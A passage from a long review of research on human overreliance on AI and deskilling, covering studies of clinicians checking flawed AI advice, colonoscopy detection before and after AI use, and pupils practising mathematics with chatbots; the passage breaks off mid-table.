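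The untaught students with ChatGPT were better at answering exam questions, but their scores don't show that they could check its answers, because a student who copies everything gets the same score as ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT answers 14 of the 20 questions correctly. A student who copies all its answers scores 14. So does a student who corrects three of its six mistakes but changes three of its right answers to wrong ones. An examiner can't tell these students apart by their total scores, so measuring how well they check answers requires looking separately at the questions ChatGPT got wrong.

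Naeem did not do this, and warns that the higher scores may reflect how quickly the AI retrieves information rather than deeper understanding. Everyone also answered the ChatGPT set last, after three rounds of practice on other questions, though practice is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot, and became more accurate with its help. The same caution applies to this result, because a good chatbot should raise almost anyone's score.

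The taught students' remaining two-point advantage could come from catching errors, from asking ChatGPT clearer questions, or from answering the easy exam questions from memory and having more time for the rest. Even with ChatGPT, the untaught students got almost seven questions wrong. In an exam they only lose marks for these, but a doctor in the same position would need to know which answers were wrong.

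### Doctors with bad advice

Knowing the subject isn't enough to prevent overreliance. The best-known early evidence comes from a study of mammograms (breast X-rays) that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were wrong. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at all three levels of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time, and there were only five of them in the study.

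The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a more recent trial, with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors saw the real recommendations. For the others, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Veeva, a site that lists clinical trials, the errors were subtle but "should be identifiable by trained doctors".

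Doctors who saw only sound advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who saw some flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The 76.1% includes three cases with sound advice, so it understates how much accuracy fell on the three with flawed advice. If the doctors in this group did as well as their colleagues when the advice was sound, they were right in only about 62% of the flawed cases. That is still a majority, presumably in part because they didn't always look at the advice.

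The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to harm from the flawed advice. The advice merely failed to help if the doctors would have diagnosed only 62% of these cases correctly by themselves, but it misled them badly if they would have diagnosed 85%. Either way, despite medical training and a course on AI, many of them couldn't recover from errors that doctors were supposed to be able to spot, or weren't interested in looking for them.

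rlsutter, in *Domain expertise doesn't save you from bad AI output*, suggests a reason why experts might be caught out. Senior researchers have spent years reading drafts by junior colleagues, and they learn what the work of someone who doesn't understand the material looks like. A muddled argument often comes with an odd citation or a misused term. A chatbot's errors may come with none of these signs, so a reader who relies on them will feel as comfortable as with a competent colleague's work.

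The blog post includes no direct test of this, but the idea fits what happened when scientists judged AI answers about their own papers. In Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues' *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), one answer described the early testing of an array of microphones. The language-processing specialist who had built the system noted that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. Knowledge of the subject clearly helped here, because the scientist who knew the project also saw that the answer got the order of the tests wrong.

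Ten other scientists then evaluated answers about their own papers. Without help, they noticed when an answer was wrong or incomplete, but a checklist of 20 types of error seemed to help them find problems they had overlooked, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations. The study was small and relied on observation and interviews, and some of the scientists might have found the same problems just by rereading the answers. Still, few people can know a subject better than scientists know their own papers. If even they benefit from a list of the mistakes that language models make, knowing those mistakes is probably a separate skill from knowing the subject.

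### Noticing an error and acting on it

A doctor's final diagnosis doesn't show whether the doctor had doubts about the advice. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured doubts and decisions separately. The researchers built an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos alone. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by two points or more, and 26 of these planted errors met their standards for a fair test. Participants were told that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had altered its scores.

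On the five-point scale, the experts' average agreement was 2.73 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. Dong and colleagues summarise how well the experts told them apart using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen correct score, with a tie counting as half. The experts' AUC was 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5 and always agreeing less with the errors would give 1.

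The AUC describes how people rank answers, but a person checking an answer has to accept or reject it. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as rejection, the experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, rejecting 29% of the scores that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But these experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, so an expert who saw a wrong score and kept her own correct one did what a checker should do. The low figures would be alarming if the AI had gone first, as it does when a nurse receives a finished medication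 plan, because a doubt that leads to no change would then let the error through.

The 44% applies only to errors that people could confirm from the video, because the researchers removed any that required outside knowledge. One video contained a real mistake that viewers needed to know biology to catch. Its narrator said that in meiosis, the type of cell division that produces eggs and sperm, DNA is copied in a stage called prophase I. Cells actually copy their DNA earlier, before division begins. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts, whose expertise was in teaching, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

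### Tutors who overruled good advice

Knowledge can also lead people to reject advice they should have taken. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Everyone first learned what makes praise effective, such as being specific and crediting a pupil's effort rather than talent. They then judged whether examples of praise met the standard, sometimes with advice from an AI that was right in 16 of every 20 cases.

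When they saw the AI's verdict without any explanation, the tutors judged 70.3% of the examples correctly and the novices 74.2%. When the AI was wrong, the tutors gave the wrong answer 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the novices. But when the AI was right, the tutors gave the wrong answer 20.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the novices. The AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the tutors lost more correct answers by doubting good advice than they gained by doubting bad advice.

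These tutors weren't much like experts, so the study doesn't show that expertise gets in the way. Their average age was 22, and without the AI they judged 69.6% of the examples correctly, slightly fewer than the novices' 71.4%. The study shows what happens when people trust their own judgement more than novices do but are no better at the task. Real experts might have overruled the AI just as often and been right.

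The examples that the AI got wrong were hard, and both groups misjudged about half of them without AI advice. Compared with no advice, wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by about 14 percentage points and the novices' by about 22.

Chen and colleagues also tried giving reasons for the AI's verdict. Written explanations made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy didn't reliably improve. People who had only the verdict took about 6 or 7 seconds per example, and those who also had a written explanation took 10 to 12.

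### When a weaker checker adds anything

In every condition, both groups were less accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time. People who used the AI would have got more right by accepting all its answers. This raises the question of what a person contributes by checking an AI that is better at the task than they are.

The answer depends on three numbers. Let p be the proportion of answers that the AI gets right, c the proportion of its errors that the checker corrects, and f the proportion of its right answers that the checker wrongly overrules. After checking, the proportion of right answers is

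p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × c

This is higher than p only if the checker corrects more answers than they spoil, which means that

c / f > p / (1 − p)

For checking to improve the answers of an AI that is right 80% of the time, the share of its errors that people correct (c) must be more than four times the share of its right answers that they spoil (f). The tutors corrected 34.0% of the AI's errors and spoiled 20.6% of its right answers, a ratio of about 1.7. The novices' ratio was about 1.8. Both groups made this AI's answers less accurate, though at the same rates they would have improved those of an AI that was right 60% of the time.

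The required ratio rises quickly as AI improves, from 19 for an AI that is right 95% of the time to 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. A checker who was useful last year may therefore do harm when checking a better model this year, even with the same knowledge and care. Approving everything would avoid the harm, but the check would then catch no errors, and the signature might lead other people to think someone had reviewed the answers.

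A checker can meet the condition even if the AI is better overall. Suppose an AI drafts prescriptions and gets 95% of them right, while a junior nurse would get 60% right by herself. She knows ten dangerous mistakes by heart, including daily methotrexate for arthritis, and overrules the AI only when she sees one of them. She will miss most of its errors, so c is small, but she will almost never make a correct prescription wrong, so f is close to zero. She improves the result even though she is much worse than the AI at writing prescriptions. To do this, she needs to know something the AI sometimes gets wrong and recognise when she can rely on her own knowledge.

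The tutors may have lacked that second ability, because they disagreed with the AI too easily and overruled it when they did. General advice to be sceptical of AI carries the same risk, because it can raise f as well as c.

Checkers who doubt an AI's answer can also ask someone else instead of overruling it. Suppose a nurse reads 1,000 lines of medication plans from an AI that is right 99% of the time, and her doubts are as accurate as those of the experts who scored the videos. (The tasks are very different, so this is only an illustration.) She would doubt about 4 of the 10 wrong lines and 99 of the 990 right ones. If she changed every line she doubted, accuracy would fall to around 90%. If she instead sent those lines to a pharmacist who spent three minutes checking each one, the pharmacist would spend about five hours and correct 4 errors.

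That is a poor use of time if the errors are spelling mistakes, but a very good one if any of them could kill a patient. A weak checker can therefore be valuable where missing an error does far more harm than raising a false alarm, as long as a false alarm leads to a question and not to a correct answer being changed. But this still depends on a pharmacist who knows the answer or can find it, because the nurse's doubts only show the pharmacist where to look.

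### Just outside one's own field

Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts do worse than novices on questions that only appear to belong to their field. According to Mars, familiar words and patterns make the problem look like ones the expert has solved before, although the causes at work are different. The expert's confidence also carries over, helped by other people's deference. As a result, the expert doesn't feel the uncertainty that would make a novice slow down, and sees no reason to check.

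Mars thinks this is most likely when two fields share a vocabulary, when people expect an immediate answer and when mistakes are discovered late. All three are common when professionals use chatbots. Thinking harder may not help, because experts think carefully using the ideas of their own field and may only find better arguments for the wrong answer.

Mars presents a theory and no new experiments. Some of the older research it draws on is relevant, such as studies in which people trained on one problem did worse than untrained people on another. But the problems in those studies had a similar structure and only looked different, whereas Mars is about problems that look alike and differ in structure. Philip Tetlock's 20-year study is weaker evidence. It found that experts' political and economic forecasts were barely better than chance, and that famous experts did worse than obscure ones.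 But forecasting politics is hard even for people who stay within their field, so the study doesn't show that working outside their fields caused the errors. It is still unproven that experts reliably do worse than novices on problems just outside the experts' fields, though it is much more plausible that experts do worse on those problems than they expect.

Methotrexate shows how this could happen. Some cancer treatments involve taking it daily for five days, at doses that can include 15 milligrams. An experienced cancer nurse covering a shift on an arthritis ward might read "methotrexate, 15 milligrams once daily" in a chatbot's plan and miss a fatal error, because the instruction matches what the nurse correctly knows about cancer treatment. A nurse who had never come across the drug might look it up.

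Chatbots also make it easier for people to work outside their fields by supplying the vocabulary. GCDI's *How AI Is Changing What It Means to Learn*, a post on a City University of New York website, describes an analysis of freelancers who look for work online. Low-skill freelancers who used language models wrote proposals on a wider range of topics, and their writing sounded more sophisticated and confident, but they were less likely to win contracts. Clients may have noticed their lack of expertise, or the freelancers may have faced stronger competitors in their new fields.

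*Cognitive Offloading to AI* advises people to be most sceptical where they know the least. This is sensible for a cancer nurse who asks a chatbot about contract law, because she knows she is ignorant of it, but it helps her little on the arthritis ward, where the work feels familiar. She would do better to ask whether she has made decisions about this kind of patient before and found out how they turned out. For arthritis patients she hasn't, so she has reason to look up even the doses she thinks she knows.

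## Do endoscopists lose skill after working with AI?

The cancer nurse on the arthritis ward never had the knowledge she needed there, but the argument about checking also predicts that people who have such knowledge will lose it once a machine takes over their work. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Bainbridge warned about fading skills among people who watch over automated industrial plants. They tend to step in when the plant is behaving oddly, which takes more skill than running it normally. Bainbridge noted that the first operators of automated plants had learned by running plants by hand, and she doubted that later generations would have the same skills.

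Stephen Casner and colleagues looked for such losses among airline pilots in 2014 by putting 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as tracking their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. This last task resembles checking an AI's answer more closely than steering does.

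Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these thinking tasks. This fits the idea that attentive supervision maintains a skill, though weaker pilots may also daydream more. Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so they couldn't show that anyone had got worse. Researchers would need to measure the same people before and after they start using a tool. Hospitals routinely collect suitable figures on colonoscopies.

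### What the AI adds to a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the tube back out. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. The standard measure of how well doctors do this is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But the rate also depends on the patients, because men and older people have more adenomas.

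Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. AI systems are meant to reduce this by analysing the live video and marking anything suspicious. The system in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, for example, draws a blue square around the area, and the doctor then decides whether it is a growth. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomised trials covering 38,986 patients. In these trials, the ENDO-AID system raised the detection rate by 26% in relative terms, which would take a doctor's detection rate from 30% to about 38%.

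A doctor can look again at a harmless fold that the AI has marked with a square, but when the AI misses an adenoma, nothing appears on the screen, and only a doctor who is searching independently will find it. Doctors therefore need to be able to find adenomas unaided even if the system never breaks down. Systems do break down, and Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, mentions cyber-attacks as one way doctors could suddenly lose their AI.

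### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested whether doctors who had become used to AI did worse without it. Four Polish centres introduced the AI system ENDO-AID in late 2021. As part of a trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while doctors got used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

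Before AI was introduced, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the true fall could be small or large.

Budzyń and colleagues also report an odds ratio, which can be adjusted for differences between the patients. The odds are the number of examinations with an adenoma divided by the number without. They were 0.40 (226/569) before the AI and 0.29 (145/503) after it, a ratio of about 0.73. Adjusting for the patients' sex, age and symptoms, and for which doctor examined them, gives a ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

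In a comment the journal published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", Healthcare in Europe reports. That description is accurate only if the doctors caused the fall and did so because they had lost skill.

### Did the patients change?

The trial randomly assigned days to AI or no AI only after the AI had arrived, so patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its arrival. Between those periods, on 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The four centres used the spare capacity to see more people from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI.

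Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that this extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the new patients at least partly replaced screening patients, so the doctors may not have been much busier. The change in patients seems the more serious problem, because people from further down a waiting list may have had milder complaints and fewer adenomas.

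Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men (45.4%, up from 38.0%), which should have raised the detection rate. But its median age was three years lower, and the main analysis adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and over. The researchers didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the groups probably remained after the adjustments.

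The examinations with AI give another reason to suspect that a change in the patients lowered the detection rate. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, which is more than on days without AI but less than the 28.4% before they had any AI. If the doctors and patients had stayed the same, and AI had helped as much as it did in the trials, the rate should have been about 36%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate both with and without AI. It is also possible that the doctors searched less well on both kinds of day and AI made up for only part of the loss.

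Budzyń and colleagues prefer the second explanation and argue that, if it is right, many trials of AI exaggerate how much it helps. In these trials, the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others, so using AI could make them worse on the days without it. Zhou replies that someone would need to check the trials to see whether the doctors in the comparison groups had used AI at all.

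The Polish data also weakly suggest that a difference in patients, rather than a loss of skill, explains the drop in detection. When doctors found any adenomas in a patient, they found an average of 1.91 before the AI was introduced and 1.92 after. If they had begun to overlook growths, they should also have found fewer in patients who had several. But they found adenomas in only 145 patients in the later period, so a modest drop in the average could have gone unnoticed.

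Rates fell most where doctors had been doing best. At the centre with the highest initial rate, the rate fell from 39.7% to about 28%, while the two weakest centres changed much less. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* calls this a paradox for excellence, in which the best doctors gain least from AI and have the most to lose. But some of the high early rates were probably due to luck, and such rates tend to fall when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. This can explain why some centres fell more than others, but it doesn't as easily explain why all four fell.

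### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if the doctors did find fewer of the adenomas that were there, they may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. The researchers offer a similar explanation, assuming that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to work without it. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí* reports that Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, has admitted that his team couldn't tell whether doctors saw less without AI or carried out the examination differently. The team also didn't find out whether the doctors' performance recovered.

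Zhou notes that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which matters because a hurried examination finds less. Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that the doctors' habits changed. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, people watching colonoscopy videos moved their eyes less when an AI was marking growths. Budzyń and colleagues also cite an experiment on mammograms in which people detected less when they expected AI support.

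In a later letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favorable explanation of the study's findings, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths might pay less attention to each frame of the video and more to exposing the whole lining of the bowel, including its blind spots. This shift could be beneficial while the AI is on. But the Polish team didn't measure how much of the lining the doctors exposed, so nobody knows whether it happened.

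The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off, as does a letter by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov that is mainly about trainees. This is sensible, but the Polish doctors were already getting a lot of practice, since they did 47% of their examinations in the second period without AI. If their skill faded anyway, doing about half their examinations unaided wasn't enough to keep it. It seems more likely that doctors with this much practice kept the skill and, if anything, used it less carefully.

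A missed adenoma is equally dangerous to the patient whether the doctor was distracted or unskilled, but the cause matters for the argument about checking. If that argument is right, the ability to find adenomas should fade without practice, because it is a learned skill. A doctor whose attention lapses is more like the students who could subtract but accepted a rigged calculator's answer.

In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say that they designed the study to generate hypotheses and not to settle the question. They compare their result with aviation research in which heavy automation weakened pilots' manual skills. (Casner and colleagues found those skills mostly intact, so aviation gives no clear precedent either.)

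### Three years in Japan

A Japanese study published a few weeks after the Polish one found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo, Ide and colleagues (2025) followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched patients with similar characteristics, leaving 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors performed the examinations.

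Okumura and colleagues tracked adenoma detection with a cumulative sum, a running score that makes gradual changes easier to see. In a simple version with a target of 25%, a doctor gains 0.75 points for each examination that finds an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each one that doesn't. The score of someone who detects adenomas in 25% of patients stays level, while the score of someone who detects them in 30% rises by 5 points per 100 examinations. If a doctor's skill faded, a graph of the score would start to bend downwards.

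Adenoma detection didn't fall in examinations without AI. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was introduced kept improving, and those who had been below 25% showed no significant change. This is almost the reverse of the Polish study, where detection fell most at the best centres, so differences in the doctors' starting detection rates can't easily explain why the two studies disagree.

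The journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is too generous in calling this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, and doctors may improve over three years for many other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. As the editorial acknowledges, the study covered one centre and no beginners, and the research team included people who had developed the AI system.

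In February 2026 the same journal published an exchange about what the doctors had found. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors had found more of the dangerous growths in examinations without AI, including invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggested that AI distracts doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths that rarely matter. If so, doctors could have a higher detection rate while examining patients less well, because a tiny adenoma counts as much as a large one.

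In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues report that doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas (the kind closest to cancer) without AI and 72 with it, a small difference between groups of equal size. The percentages, 4.6% and 3.0%, differ more, apparently because they are shares of all growths found and the AI group had more small ones. The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss. But the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, and it is difficult to believe that a few squares around tiny growths made doctors overlook tumours of that size. Okumura and colleagues think the patients probably differed in some way that the matching missed. This is reasonable, but it also means that the matching was imperfect, which makes the study's other comparisons a little less secure.

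No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a large analysis of American health records in which the rate of cancers appearing between examinations was nearly half what it had been before doctors started using AI. This is encouraging, but like the Polish study, the analysis compares newer practice with older practice, so other changes could have contributed.

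### Taking the AI away in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the closest thing to a replication so far, though Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven were not. The researchers counted examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the lining, adenoma or not, so this measure doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

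| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, they were no better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Three of the six found polyps less often at the end than at the beginning, and three more often.

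For the experienced doctors, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller one remains possible. The odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval runs from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two. The results for the inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The group was also still learning during the year and a half or so between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress may have hidden some loss.

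Lenharo (2026) wrote a month later in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that evidence suggests AI-driven deskilling is starting to happen in medicine. The article also mentions a survey in which 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry is reasonable, but together the colonoscopy studies provide only weak evidence that it has come true.

### Why the results differ, and what would settle it

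Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Perhaps people search less carefully while they are used to relying on AI, and recover when it is gone. But this can't explain the Japanese results, because doctors there also worked both with and without AI throughout. The explanation would fit all three studies only if the lapse lasted just a few months, so that a three-year trend didn't show it.

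A simpler explanation is that the group of Polish patients changed when screening stopped, and that the doctors' performance fell by much less than six points or not at all. This fits both the low detection rate on days with AI and the results from Japan and Norway. This explanation isn't proven, and none of the three studies rules out a slow loss of skill over ten years of constant use. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the Polish result as an early signal, which seems about right.

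Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which researchers would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for, say, six months and then swap the groups. Throughout the trial, both groups would also examine some randomly assigned patients without AI. If patients had fewer adenomas in one season, both groups would find fewer, so the comparison would still be fair. The researchers would record how long each inspection took and keep measuring performance after AI use ended to see whether any loss of skill was permanent.

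To tell a loss of skill from a loss of attention, researchers could test the doctors on recorded videos, telling them that some contain adenomas and paying them for each one they find. Doctors who do worse with patients but as well as before on the videos have kept the skill.

The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group, or about 3,400 if the true fall is only three points. Both figures should be higher because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. A three-point fall would matter because doctors would miss adenomas in roughly one in ten of the patients in whom they now find them.

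### Go players who improved

Working with AI can also improve how well people perform without it. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program stronger than any human to rate more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. Players made better moves after AI had surpassed them, and they more often tried moves that nobody had played before.

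An AI rated the moves, so players who had only memorised the openings it rates highly would also score higher. But the scores do measure unaided performance, because professionals are not allowed to consult a program during a tournament game. They use the AI to study, when it can show them a better move and how the game might have continued, so it adds feedback without reducing their practice.

During an examination, an endoscopist's AI often puts its square on the screen before she has finished looking, so she doesn't find out whether she would have seen the adenoma unaided. Some doctors may learn from the squares anyway, and Okumura and colleagues suggest that this is why the better Japanese doctors kept improving. A system could make such learning easier by waiting until the doctor has inspected a stretch of bowel, then marking whatever she passed over. She would search as carefully as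 if she were alone and then see what she had missed, but going back for it would make the examination longer.

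## School mathematics with a chatbot

Unlike endoscopists with decades of experience, who have a skill to lose, pupils who are still learning a topic may never acquire the skill (never-skilling). In the best-known test of this, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics among nearly a thousand pupils at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.

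The pupils had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem had a closely similar practice problem, and both parts counted towards the pupils' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with one of three kinds of help:

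- textbooks and notes, with no AI
- an open chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT
- a version of the same chatbot that gave hints

One problem asked for the equation of the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The open chatbot usually gave an answer when a pupil asked for one. The hint version's instructions included the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as taking the slope to be 2 when it is 2/3. They also told the chatbot never to give the full solution, and to start by asking a stuck pupil about the slopes of parallel lines.

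These were the average scores out of 100, after adjustment for differences such as the pupils' earlier grades:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint version | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Exam scores were low, so the 17% drop was only 5.4 points out of 100, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. Pupils with the hint version did 127% better in practice than those without AI. The hints prevented the loss on the exam but produced no detectable gain there.

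### What the pupils asked for

Pupils mostly used the open chatbot to get answers. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that in the last session, pupils asked for the answer in 36% of their first messages about a problem and just repeated the question in another 26%. They asked for help in only 9%. With the hint version, pupils proposed their own answer in 24% of first messages and asked for help in 22%.

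Copying was a poor strategy because GPT-4 often got these problems wrong. Bastani and colleagues typed "what is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and the chatbot was right only 51% of the time. Its reasoning was faulty in 42% of cases, and it made an arithmetic error in 8%. Pupils' practice scores fell on problems that the chatbot often got wrong, and arithmetic errors lowered scores about as much as faulty reasoning did. High-school pupils know enough arithmetic to catch many such errors, so the researchers think that most were copying without reading. Some pupils may have been unable to recognize the faulty reasoning, but the effect of the arithmetic errors suggests that many didn't check the answers.

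The chatbot's errors don't seem to explain the poor exam results. If pupils had learned its faulty methods, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it reasoned wrongly about, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence of this. A more accurate model might therefore do just as much harm, because pupils who copy correct answers get no more practice than those who copy wrong ones. Greater accuracy might still help during practice sessions. The researchers' estimates suggest that when the open chatbot always got a problem right, it helped pupils in those sessions about as much as the hint version did.

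The hint version withheld the solution and also had the right answer in its instructions, so either difference could have protected the pupils. Withholding the solution is the more likely reason, since the errors apparently did little harm to exam results.

Pupils misjudged how much the chatbots had helped them. Those who had used the open chatbot did worse on the exam but didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used the hint version did no better than they would have otherwise, but thought they had. Pupils who believe their practice went well have little reason to practise differently.

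### Why an easy answer teaches little

The usual explanation is what the psychologists Elizabeth and Robert Bjork call desirable difficulties, which are obstacles that slow learners during practice but help them remember later. To find the line through (−2, 3), a pupil has to recall that parallel lines have the same slope and how to get the slope from an equation. The effort of recalling these facts strengthens her memory of them, as in Karpicke and Blunt's experiment with the text on sea otters. If she takes the slope to be 2 and then finds out why that is wrong, she also learns something about equations of this form. A pupil who copies the answer skips both the recall and the correction.

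The difficulty is desirable only if the learner can overcome it. A pupil who has never heard of slopes will learn little by staring at the problem for ten minutes and would be better off reading a solution. A good hint gives her just enough help to start, so she can do the rest herself. The theory also helps explain why pupils misjudged their learning, since practice that goes smoothly feels successful even when the chatbot did most of the work.

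### A quarter of an hour with GPT-5

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments of about 15 minutes each with 1,222 American adults. In the first, people worked through 12 increasingly hard fraction problems. Some worked alone, while others could use GPT-5, which had the solutions in its instructions, and could get an answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone.

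People earned the same amount however well they did, and they could skip any problem. The researchers therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone has given up. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading comprehension questions. These are the results for the last three problems, which nobody had help with:

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
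|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
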